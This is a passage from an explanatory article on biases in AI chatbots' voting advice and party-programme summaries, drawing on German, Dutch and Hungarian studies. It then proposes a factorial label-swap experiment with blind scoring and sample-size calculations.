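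The study can't show why wahl.chat did best on the AfD, because it had no closed-book condition and did not publish the passages behind each answer. The party's programme may be unusually clear, or wahl.chat may have drawn the right answers from the party's reputation. The tools were also changing, and when Dormuth and colleagues repeated some checks about a week later, they could not reproduce all their results, especially for wahl.chat.

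Neither tool's makers appear to have published a direct reply, but Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) interviewed wahl.chat's founder, Michel Schimpf, in *Fact check*. He argued that ChatGPT might rely on a biased website, whereas his team had made sure that wahl.chat relied on programmes and told users when it found no answer. He conceded that wahl.chat was still probabilistic. In the German study, wahl.chat was asked whether the Greens wanted to abolish higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It once inferred that they were probably against it, but two days later it answered, as Schimpf described, that the material contained no explicit position.

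### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested the voting advice Gemini 3 Flash gave without a party programme. In a survey after the 2025 German election, 6,022 voters had given their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy versus economic growth as numbers from 1 to 11, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Gemini received these numbers in files of 20 respondents each and had to name the party each person should vote for. The prompt neither supplied party positions nor asked Gemini to search for them, so the model had to match voters to parties from what it had learned in training.

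For comparison, Atkinson and Saproza calculated how well each party *j* fitted each voter:

congruence*ⱼ* = −Σ *wᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *wᵢ* is its importance to the voter, and *zᵢⱼ* is party *j*'s position on that issue according to the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey. A perfect match scores 0, and disagreement on important issues lowers the score most. This "proximity model" recommends the party with the highest score.

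Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19 or 20% for the proximity model. It recommended Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%, and hardly ever recommended the BSW. About 68% of its recommendations matched the proximity model's, and most of the rest were for a party on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the proximity model had matched with the CDU/CSU or FDP, while Gemini recommended the SPD to most of those matched with Die Linke. On a second run, 85% of the recommendations were the same and the parties' shares hardly changed, so chance does not explain the extra AfD recommendations.

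A reputation effect could produce this pattern. The AfD is famous for opposing immigration, and immigration was one of only three issues in the data. A model that strongly associates the two might recommend the AfD to anyone who wants less immigration, even if the CDU/CSU is closer to that person's views. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data than smaller parties such as Die Linke and the BSW. That would help explain why Die Linke lost recommendations to the SPD, but not why the CDU/CSU, Germany's largest party, lost them to the AfD.

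They also suggest that Gemini may place parties differently from the experts. Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration, where 11 is the most restrictive, and experts place the CDU/CSU at 8 and the AfD at 11. The voter is 1 point from the CDU/CSU and 2 from the AfD, so the proximity model recommends the CDU/CSU. If Gemini placed the CDU/CSU at 6, that distance would be 3 points and it would recommend the AfD. The error would then be in the CDU/CSU's position, and the AfD's reputation could be accurate.

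Gemini may also have used a different, directional rule, under which voters prefer the party that most strongly supports their side of an issue. One version multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's. With a midpoint of 6, the same voter gives the CDU/CSU a score of (9 − 6) × (8 − 6) = 6 and the AfD (9 − 6) × (11 − 6) = 15, so Gemini could have every position right and still recommend the AfD. However, this rule should also favour Die Linke over the more moderate SPD, and Gemini favoured the SPD.

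A general political leaning is a less likely explanation. When Dormuth and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models for their own views on the Wahl-O-Mat statements, the answers agreed with the AfD 28% of the time on average, compared with 79% for the Greens. If Gemini has a similar leaning and its advice reflected that, it should have recommended the AfD less often than the proximity model did.

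The benchmark is an expert survey, so the study compares Gemini's picture of the parties with the experts' picture, and neither comes directly from a programme. In a simple follow-up, researchers could ask Gemini to place the seven parties on the three scales, then put those placements into the formula. If the formula then also produced the AfD's excess, Gemini's picture of the parties would explain it; otherwise, the cause would lie in how Gemini chose between them. Researchers could also give Gemini the experts' placements under labels such as "Party A" to test whether the party names matter.

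The advice was often useful despite these problems. For just over half of the voters, the party Gemini chose fitted their views on the three issues better than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it fitted worse.

### Dutch and Hungarian audits

Audits of voting advice run the usual question backwards. They give a chatbot a party's positions without its name and check whether it finds the party. Its answer depends on two things:

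P(party | views) ∝ P(views | party) × P(party)

The first factor on the right is what the model associates with the party. The second is how likely the model is to name the party when given no views. Suppose a set of views fits a new party four times as well as an older one, but the model is ten times as likely to name the older party in general. The model then favours the older party by 10 to 4. It can therefore name the wrong party even if it associates the right positions with both.

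The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots before the October 2025 election (*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). Its researchers used the statements in two established voting tools to build voter profiles that each matched a particular party, then asked the chatbots for each profile's top three parties. They found a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which most left-wing progressive profiles led to the alliance GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative ones to Geert Wilders's PVV. The chatbots almost never recommended parties in the centre.

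Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that the test used 200 profiles per party and that the chatbots recommended one of these two parties in 56% of cases. With about 15 parties in parliament, two of them should have come first roughly 13% of the time. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt* reports that one chatbot recommended one of the two in more than 80% of cases.

PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were also the parties that forecasters expected to win the most seats, so prominence, the second factor in the formula, may have led the chatbots to favour them. But prominence doesn't explain why the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often, and almost never recommended the Christian Democrats (CDA), who have led many Dutch governments. Similarly, some models in a Danish study never put Venstre first, although it is one of Denmark's oldest and best-known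 parties (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

The Dutch chatbots may also have had trouble telling similar parties apart. The authority concluded that nobody can find out why a voter receives a particular recommendation, because neither the chatbots nor the models behind them are transparent. Its results therefore can't show whether the chatbots learned a party's reputation in training or found it on the web.

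*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the civil liberties group Liberties, describes the Hungarian audit. Researchers gave free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini sets of views that matched the positions of five parties. They ran each set ten times with each of two prompts, one asking for advice and the other for percentage matches. The table shows the advice results for the two leading parties, so each percentage comes from only ten answers.

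| Chatbot and profile | Named the matching party as the best fit | Mentioned Tisza at all |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 50% | 10% |
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 10% | 70% |

ChatGPT seems to have largely left Tisza out of its comparisons. It never gave the party a percentage match, and in half of its answers to the Tisza profile it named the much smaller Democratic Coalition as the closest party. Gemini usually mentioned Tisza and gave it a percentage match 90% of the time, but matched the Tisza profile to the party only once in ten attempts. Gemini's main problem may therefore have been wrong or limited information about the party's positions.

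Both chatbots also included parties that were not standing, such as Momentum, in nearly all of their answers. The voters' views could not have suggested that Momentum was on the ballot, so the error likely came from outdated information, either in training or on the web. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, a news report on the full study, notes that Tisza's rapid rise after 2024 may have made older information misleading. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* recounts that Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority.

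Both audits measured recommendations, not summaries of programmes. A chatbot could fail to match a list of Tisza's views to the party and still describe those views correctly when a user names Tisza and supplies its programme.

### Do programme-based chatbots inform voters?

A chatbot can improve voters' knowledge of party positions even if some of its answers are wrong, because many voters know little to begin with. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments with young adults and a "VAA Bot" that retrieved its information from official party documents. The bot improved participants' knowledge of party positions but had weaker effects on which party they preferred and how they rated the parties.

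This is better evidence than users' own impressions. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) had 331 people in Germany discuss the 2024 European election with a GPT-4o chatbot before the vote. Participants found it informative and easy to use, and those with less education were more likely to feel informed. But this chatbot had no programmes to search. Users who learned each party's reputation from it might feel as well informed as users who learned what was in the programmes.

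Even the VAA Bot's result covers only what voters learned about parties' stances, not whether they knew how much space a programme gives each issue.

A chatbot can also give answers written by people instead of a language model. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien about a Dutch chatbot that explains difficult terms and statements with text written by researchers. It can answer fewer questions than a language model can, but its makers can check every answer before the election.

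### Rerunning an answer from its saved passages

The operator of a voting tool can find out where a particular answer came from by keeping a log and then repeating the writing stage with parts of the retrieved text removed. The log must include the user's question, every search query, the retrieved passages in their original order, the final prompt and the exact model version.

In a hypothetical case, a web-searching chatbot summarises the AfD's positions. Its operator sorts the saved passages into programme text and third-party text and runs the same prompt in four ways. The shares below are invented and continue the earlier example, in which migration takes up 10% of the programme.

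| Text given to the model | Migration's share of the summary |
|---|---|
| Everything retrieved | 30% |
| Programme passages only | 26% |
| Third-party pages only | 36% |
| Neither | 40% |

Removing the third-party pages lowers migration's share from 30% to 26%, so those pages account for 4 points of the excess. In the earlier example, the model gave migration 22% when it had the whole programme, which suggests that another 4 points arise because the search picked too many migration passages from the programme. The other 12 points remain even with the whole programme in the context. Swapping the party's name can show how many of them come from the name.

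When no programme is present, the third-party pages instead lower migration's share from 40% to 36%, because in this example they are less one-sided than the model's closed-book picture. A researcher who compared only these two conditions would conclude that web pages reduce the stereotype, although they strengthen it in the answer that users see.

For a question about a single position, the log can also help show where an error arose. If WAHLWEISE's makers had saved the passages retrieved for its answer on Ukraine, they could have checked whether the SPD's paragraph on military aid was among them. If it was missing, the search failed, whereas if it was there, the model failed to use it. If removing other passages then corrected the answer, those passages had caused the error.

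The operator has to sort the text passage by passage, since a news article may quote the programme and a party's website may attack its rivals. Removing text shortens the prompt, which can itself change the answer, so the operator should fill the gaps with unrelated text of similar length. With neither source, some models will decline to answer, and the operator should count those refusals separately instead of treating them as neutral positions. The operator also needs to run each condition many times.

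Saved passages also reflect the original query. If the model added "migration" to the search, every rerun uses passages that word helped select. To test the query's effect, the operator has to search again with several neutral wordings and compare the passages returned. Ordinary users can't do most of this with a commercial chatbot, which typically shows links but not the exact text it placed in the prompt. They can still turn off web search, upload the programme and ask again, which approximates the programme-only condition.

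## One experiment that separates the explanations

A label swap can show that a party's name changes a model's answers, and a reversed passage can show that the model used the text. Researchers who run these tests on different programmes and models can't compare the size of the two effects or tell whether the name matters more for some texts than for others. A single study could do both by running the two tests on the same programmes and models. Nobody appears to have done this for party programmes, so the design below is a proposal.

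Peters and colleagues came closest, but they mostly changed one thing at a time and never hid the party names on reversed passages, so the cause of the extra softening there remains unclear. A factorial experiment avoids this gap because researchers test every combination of the things they vary.

### Two texts under two labels

Political scientists have used factorial designs to study voters. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, gave American adults a news article about a change that either expanded or cut coverage under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The article named no parties, reported that Democrats backed the change and Republicans opposed it, or reported the reverse, which made six versions in all. In two experiments with more than 6,000 people, switching between expansion and cuts moved readers'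 attitudes by 21% to 28% of the scale, and reversing the parties moved them by 9% to 11%. Bullock measured approval of a policy, but the same design works for measuring understanding of a text.

Suppose party A is known for restricting immigration and party B for welcoming it. A language model reads a passage from each party's programme twice, once under party A's name and once under party B's, and each time rates the passage from 0 (most restrictive) to 10 (most open).

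| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| **Text A** | 2 | 3 |
| **Text B** | 7 | 8 |

The four scores give three results:

text effect = ((7 − 2) + (8 − 3)) / 2 = 5

label effect = ((3 − 2) + (8 − 7)) / 2 = 1

interaction = (8 − 7) − (3 − 2) = 0

The model's scores depend mostly on the text, but party B's name makes either text score one point more open, so the interaction is zero. A researcher who used only the real pairings would see scores of 2 and 8, and could not tell that the names account for one of the six points between them. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4, has this problem because its source headers always changed together with the texts under them. It reports one combined effect and concedes that it cannot separate the effect of the headers from that of the texts.

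Now suppose the label matters only when the text is vague. The model reads an explicit and a vague passage on the same subject.

| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| **"We will admit fewer immigrants"** | 2 | 2 |
| **"Immigration will be clearly regulated"** | 3 | 7 |

The label effect is 0 for the explicit passage and 4 for the vague one, so the interaction is 4. The average of 2 describes neither passage. A Bayesian reader would also rely on the party's name when the text leaves the question open, so this pattern would not be evidence of a stereotype. A large label effect for the explicit passage (top row) would be evidence of one. Explicit passages should not score 0 or 10, because a label could not push those scores past the end of the scale, which would make its effect look too small.

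Research on voters has found interactions of this kind. Bullock's *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011) summarises a 1993 study by Rahn in which changing candidates' positions moved attitudes by 11% to 14% of the scale when readers saw no party labels, but by only 1% to 6% when they did. The appendix lists eleven earlier studies that varied party labels together with something else, only six of which allowed an estimate of the effect of policy content.

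*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found a nearly pure label effect. The study told language models acting as judges that the work they were scoring was their own or another model's, regardless of who had produced it. The average scores for the two true sources were 4.92 and 4.91 under the "own" label and 4.50 and 4.48 under the "other" label. The label changed the score by about 0.43 points and the true source by no more than 0.02. The researchers had matched the material for quality, so they expected the true source to make little difference. Texts A and B, by contrast, differ on purpose, so a faithful model should score them differently.

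### Adding the other conditions

The two-by-two design measures how much a label matters but does not explain why. Further conditions can narrow down the causes.

Each text should also appear under a neutral label and several invented party names, to separate a party's reputation from the effect of naming any source. This control has to be run separately for each model because that effect can differ between models. When Germani and Spitale attributed statements to "a person" instead of leaving the source blank, agreement rose by 0.67% for OpenAI's o3-mini but fell slightly for three other models.

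In a closed-book run, the model rates each party from memory on the same 0 to 10 scale and gives the issue shares needed for the reputation weight. This run belongs in a separate session because models follow a document less reliably after answering from memory. In another session, the researcher asks the model to pick the author of each masked text from a list and compares its success rate with guessing.

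The researcher runs all these conditions with web search off, then repeats them with it on and saves the retrieved pages. For each explanation, the table shows the results expected if it alone applied. The baseline is a party's own programme under its own name with web search off, and "same" means no change from it.

| Explanation | Another party's text | Another party's name | Invented or neutral name | No document | Chapters reordered | Web search on |
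|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading the document** | Follows the new text | Same | Same | No answer | Same | Same |
| **Trained reputation** | Changes less than the text does | Moves towards the new party's reputation | Loses the pull of the reputation | Gives the reputation | Same | Same |
| **Retrieved reputation** | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Moves towards the retrieved pages |
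| **General softening** | Milder than the new text | Equally mild | Equally mild | No text to compare | Equally mild | Equally mild |
| **Position in the document** | Favours the new text's first chapters | Same | Same | No effect | Favours the new first chapters | Same |
| **Recognising the author** | Moves towards the new author's reputation | Keeps the pull of the real author's reputation | Keeps the pull of the real author's reputation | No effect | Same | May find pages about the real author |

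Real answers will probably mix several of these patterns, and some models draw more on the end of a document than the beginning. A model may also soften some parties' texts more than others. If it softens a text more under the AfD's name than under an invented name, the extra softening is a label effect.

The hardest explanations to tell apart are that the model reads the document and that it recognises the author, because changing the name has little effect in either case. Reversing the position in a passage and putting an invented name on it can help. A model that reads the text will report the reversed position, while one that recognises the author and relies on its reputation will report the original. Asking the model who wrote the passage is a useful second check, but a model may recognise an author it can't name. With an open model, researchers could then use activation patching on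 the passages where the label has the largest effect.

The effect of search can depend on the party label, because the party's name helps determine which pages the model finds. Suppose migration takes up 22% of the summary without search and 27% with it under the AfD's name, but 16% and 17% under invented names. Search then adds 5 percentage points under the real name and 1 under the invented ones, so 4 points of the increase under the real name depend on the name itself.

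The number of conditions grows quickly but remains manageable. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested prompts about political action that were for or against a government and had high or low potential for collective action. The prompts were set in China, another country or invented places. Over 18 policy topics, this made 2 × 2 × 3 × 18 = 216 prompts, and 12 non-political controls brought the total to 228 per model. Testing short passages from party programmes would take about as much compute. Whole programmes take more, so researchers could test every combination on passages and only the most important ones on full summaries.

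### Choosing the programmes

The best programmes for this experiment depart from the party's reputation on some issues and match it on others. The AfD's 2025 programme is a good candidate because it gives the party's best-known theme less space than the party's image suggests. The matching issues show how the model performs when programme and reputation agree. Researchers should use one set of closed-book answers to choose the issues and a fresh set to measure the reputation. They will tend to choose issues on which the first answers happened to be extreme, so reusing those answers would lead them to overestimate the gap between programme and reputation.

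Parties that changed course after a model's training cutoff provide a natural version of the reversed passage. The model cannot have learned the new position in training, so if it reports that position with web search off, it has probably used the document. If it reports the old one, it has probably relied on memory. The researcher doesn't have to edit the text, and the rest of the programme is consistent with the change. But such parties are rare, and the researcher has to confirm with a closed-book question that the model still gives the old position.

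If reputation causes the label effects, they should be weaker for new parties, which appear less in the models' training data. If a new party's name changes answers as much as a famous one's, reputation is a less likely cause. Whether a party counts as new should depend on how much information the model has about it, which the closed-book run measures, and not just on the party's age. The BSW, for example, was founded in 2024 but carries the name of Sahra Wagenknecht, who was already a well-known politician, so her reputation could affect a model's answers about the party.

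The study also needs explicit and vague passages that match in subject, length and tone. It is better to write two versions of the same passage than to use existing ones, because parties may be vague about different issues from those on which they are clear. People should then rate the versions without seeing a party name. They should agree on the position of the explicit version and disagree or choose the middle of the scale for the vague one. They should also check the tone, because Peters and colleagues' rewritten passages used more forceful language than the originals.

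### Keeping a label swap coherent

A swap has to change more than the party's name, because a text that names the Greens but still praises an FPÖ leader contradicts itself.

Bullock's articles show how much editing a short text needs. In the version where Democrats supported expanding Medicaid, 80 of 89 House Democrats voted for the bill and 62 of 69 Republicans voted against it. The reversed version swapped the two parties' figures, along with the party of the fictional governor and of the legislators quoted for and against the bill. In the version without party labels, one legislator became an independent and another became the chair of a nonprofit group. The arguments for and against expansion stayed the same whichever party made them.

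The researcher can turn a programme into a template with gaps for the party's name, its members, its leader and its youth organisation, then fill the gaps to suit each label. The version with the real party's name should go through the same template, so that every version has had the same editing. The researcher should delete from all versions any passage that fits only one party, such as a boast about what its ministers achieved in government.

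Slogans often contain policy. "Our country first" suggests a position on immigration and trade, so swapping it for another party's slogan changes the policy content as well as the party label. The safest choice is to remove all slogans. Leaders' names bring their own reputations, so the main comparison should leave them out, and a separate one can add them back to measure their effect.

Careful editing does not prevent the problem described in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018), that changing one detail also changes what readers believe about other details. For example, calling a country a democracy affects where people think it is. Similarly, the Greens' name could lead a model to treat a text as older or satirical, or to treat the party as being in government. Researchers can ask the model in a separate session when the text appeared and whether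 it is genuine. If the answers differ between labels, reputation may not be the only cause of the label effect. Swapping labels between neighbouring parties should reduce this risk.

A bare name is the better starting point for an invented party, because a description such as "a rural conservative party" would give it a reputation. Researchers usually assume that detailed material is more realistic but gives them less control, although Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues see reason to question this trade-off in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*.

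### Repeated runs and blind scoring

Peters and colleagues collected one answer to each question with a fixed prompt, at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a new label raises the chance of the answer "pro-immigration" from 45% to 55%. A model that always gives its most likely answer will appear to reverse its position, whereas a much larger rise, from 55% to 95%, would leave its answer unchanged.

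It is better to keep the normal temperature and average several runs. In Miller's example, where answers are right or wrong and the questions vary evenly in difficulty, two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also affects the result. In an example with 164 programming questions from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant with one run and no pairing. Comparing them question by question and averaging many runs lowered this to 2 to 4 points.

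Each run should also use one of several neutral prompts, with the same set for every label, because an effect that appears with only one wording is weak evidence about the party.

People should score at least a sample of the answers without knowing which text or label the model received. Party labels influenced the Austrian coders, so the researcher has to mask the party names in the answers first. An automatic scorer can handle the rest if its scores match theirs on the sample.

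The scorers should record position, emphasis and tone separately, because a label can affect one and not another. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a model rated the same text slightly higher when the prompt presented it as the model's own work than when the prompt presented it as another assistant's. But in a related test, the model corrected every wrong answer under both labels.

Before looking at any party, the researcher should compare two batches of answers to identical prompts. If the analysis finds a difference where none exists, something is wrong with the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test and also sets limits in advance for what counts as no meaningful difference. A label study could, for example, set this limit at 0.25 points on the 0 to 10 scale and conclude that the model ignores the label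 only if the whole margin of error falls within it. Failing to find an effect in a small study is much weaker evidence that the model ignores the label.

### Analysing results by programme

The researcher averages the runs for each passage and label, subtracts one label's average from the other's, and averages these differences within each programme. The final result gives every programme equal weight, so that one with 40 passages doesn't count four times as much as one with 10.

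Margins of error also have to reflect the number of programmes, because passages from one programme share an author, a style and a party and so are not independent evidence. Miller gives real figures for three tests. In two of them, allowing for related questions roughly doubled the standard error in one and tripled it in the other. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

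An alternative is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each programme its own starting point. It assumes that passages are related to the same degree in every programme. The simpler method does not need this assumption, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing the two. In a label study, the regression should also let the label effect vary between programmes, because the researcher wants to measure that variation too.

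### How many passages the study needs

Suppose we give a model each passage twice, once under the real party's name and once under an invented one, and check whether it reports the passage's position correctly. In 80% of these pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. In 12.5%, only the answer under the invented name is right, and in 7.5%, only the answer under the real name is. The real name therefore lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points.

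McNemar's test checks whether the pairs that disagree lean in one direction more than chance would explain. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, gives the basis for calculating the number of pairs:

*n* = ((1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²)) / *δ*)²

Here *d* is the share of pairs that disagree and *δ* is the difference to detect. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when the name has no effect. The number 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With *d* = 0.20 and *δ* = 0.05,

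*n* = ((1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.444) / 0.05)² ≈ 625.

If only 10% of pairs disagreed, about 310 pairs would be enough, so a pilot study should estimate *d* first. Testing whether the label effect is 5 points larger on vague passages than on explicit ones takes about 2,500 pairs, half of each kind, because the test compares two differences that each have random error.

The figure of 625 assumes that every pair is independent. If the AfD's name distorts one passage in its programme, it may well distort the others in the same way, so the tenth passage adds less information than the first. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by

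design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of passages per programme and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a programme are. In a label study, *ρ* refers to the differences between labels. A programme that is hard to read under every name does not raise it, because the difficulty cancels out within each pair. Nobody has estimated *ρ* for label effects on party programmes. In educational research, most values are between 0 and 0.20, and the table uses 0.20 as a cautious assumption.

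| Passages per programme | Design effect | Pairs needed | Programmes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 625 | 625 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1,125 | 225 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1,750 | 175 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 6,750 | 135 |

Taking more passages from each programme soon stops helping. Even with unlimited passages from each, the study would need 125 programmes. Adding programmes therefore helps more than adding passages, and repeated runs of the same passage cannot replace either.

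Benoit and Laver's collection of 246 programmes would be large enough, but models may have seen many of those texts in training. Programmes published after a model's cutoff are much scarcer. With 30 of them and ten passages from each, the 300 pairs would carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.
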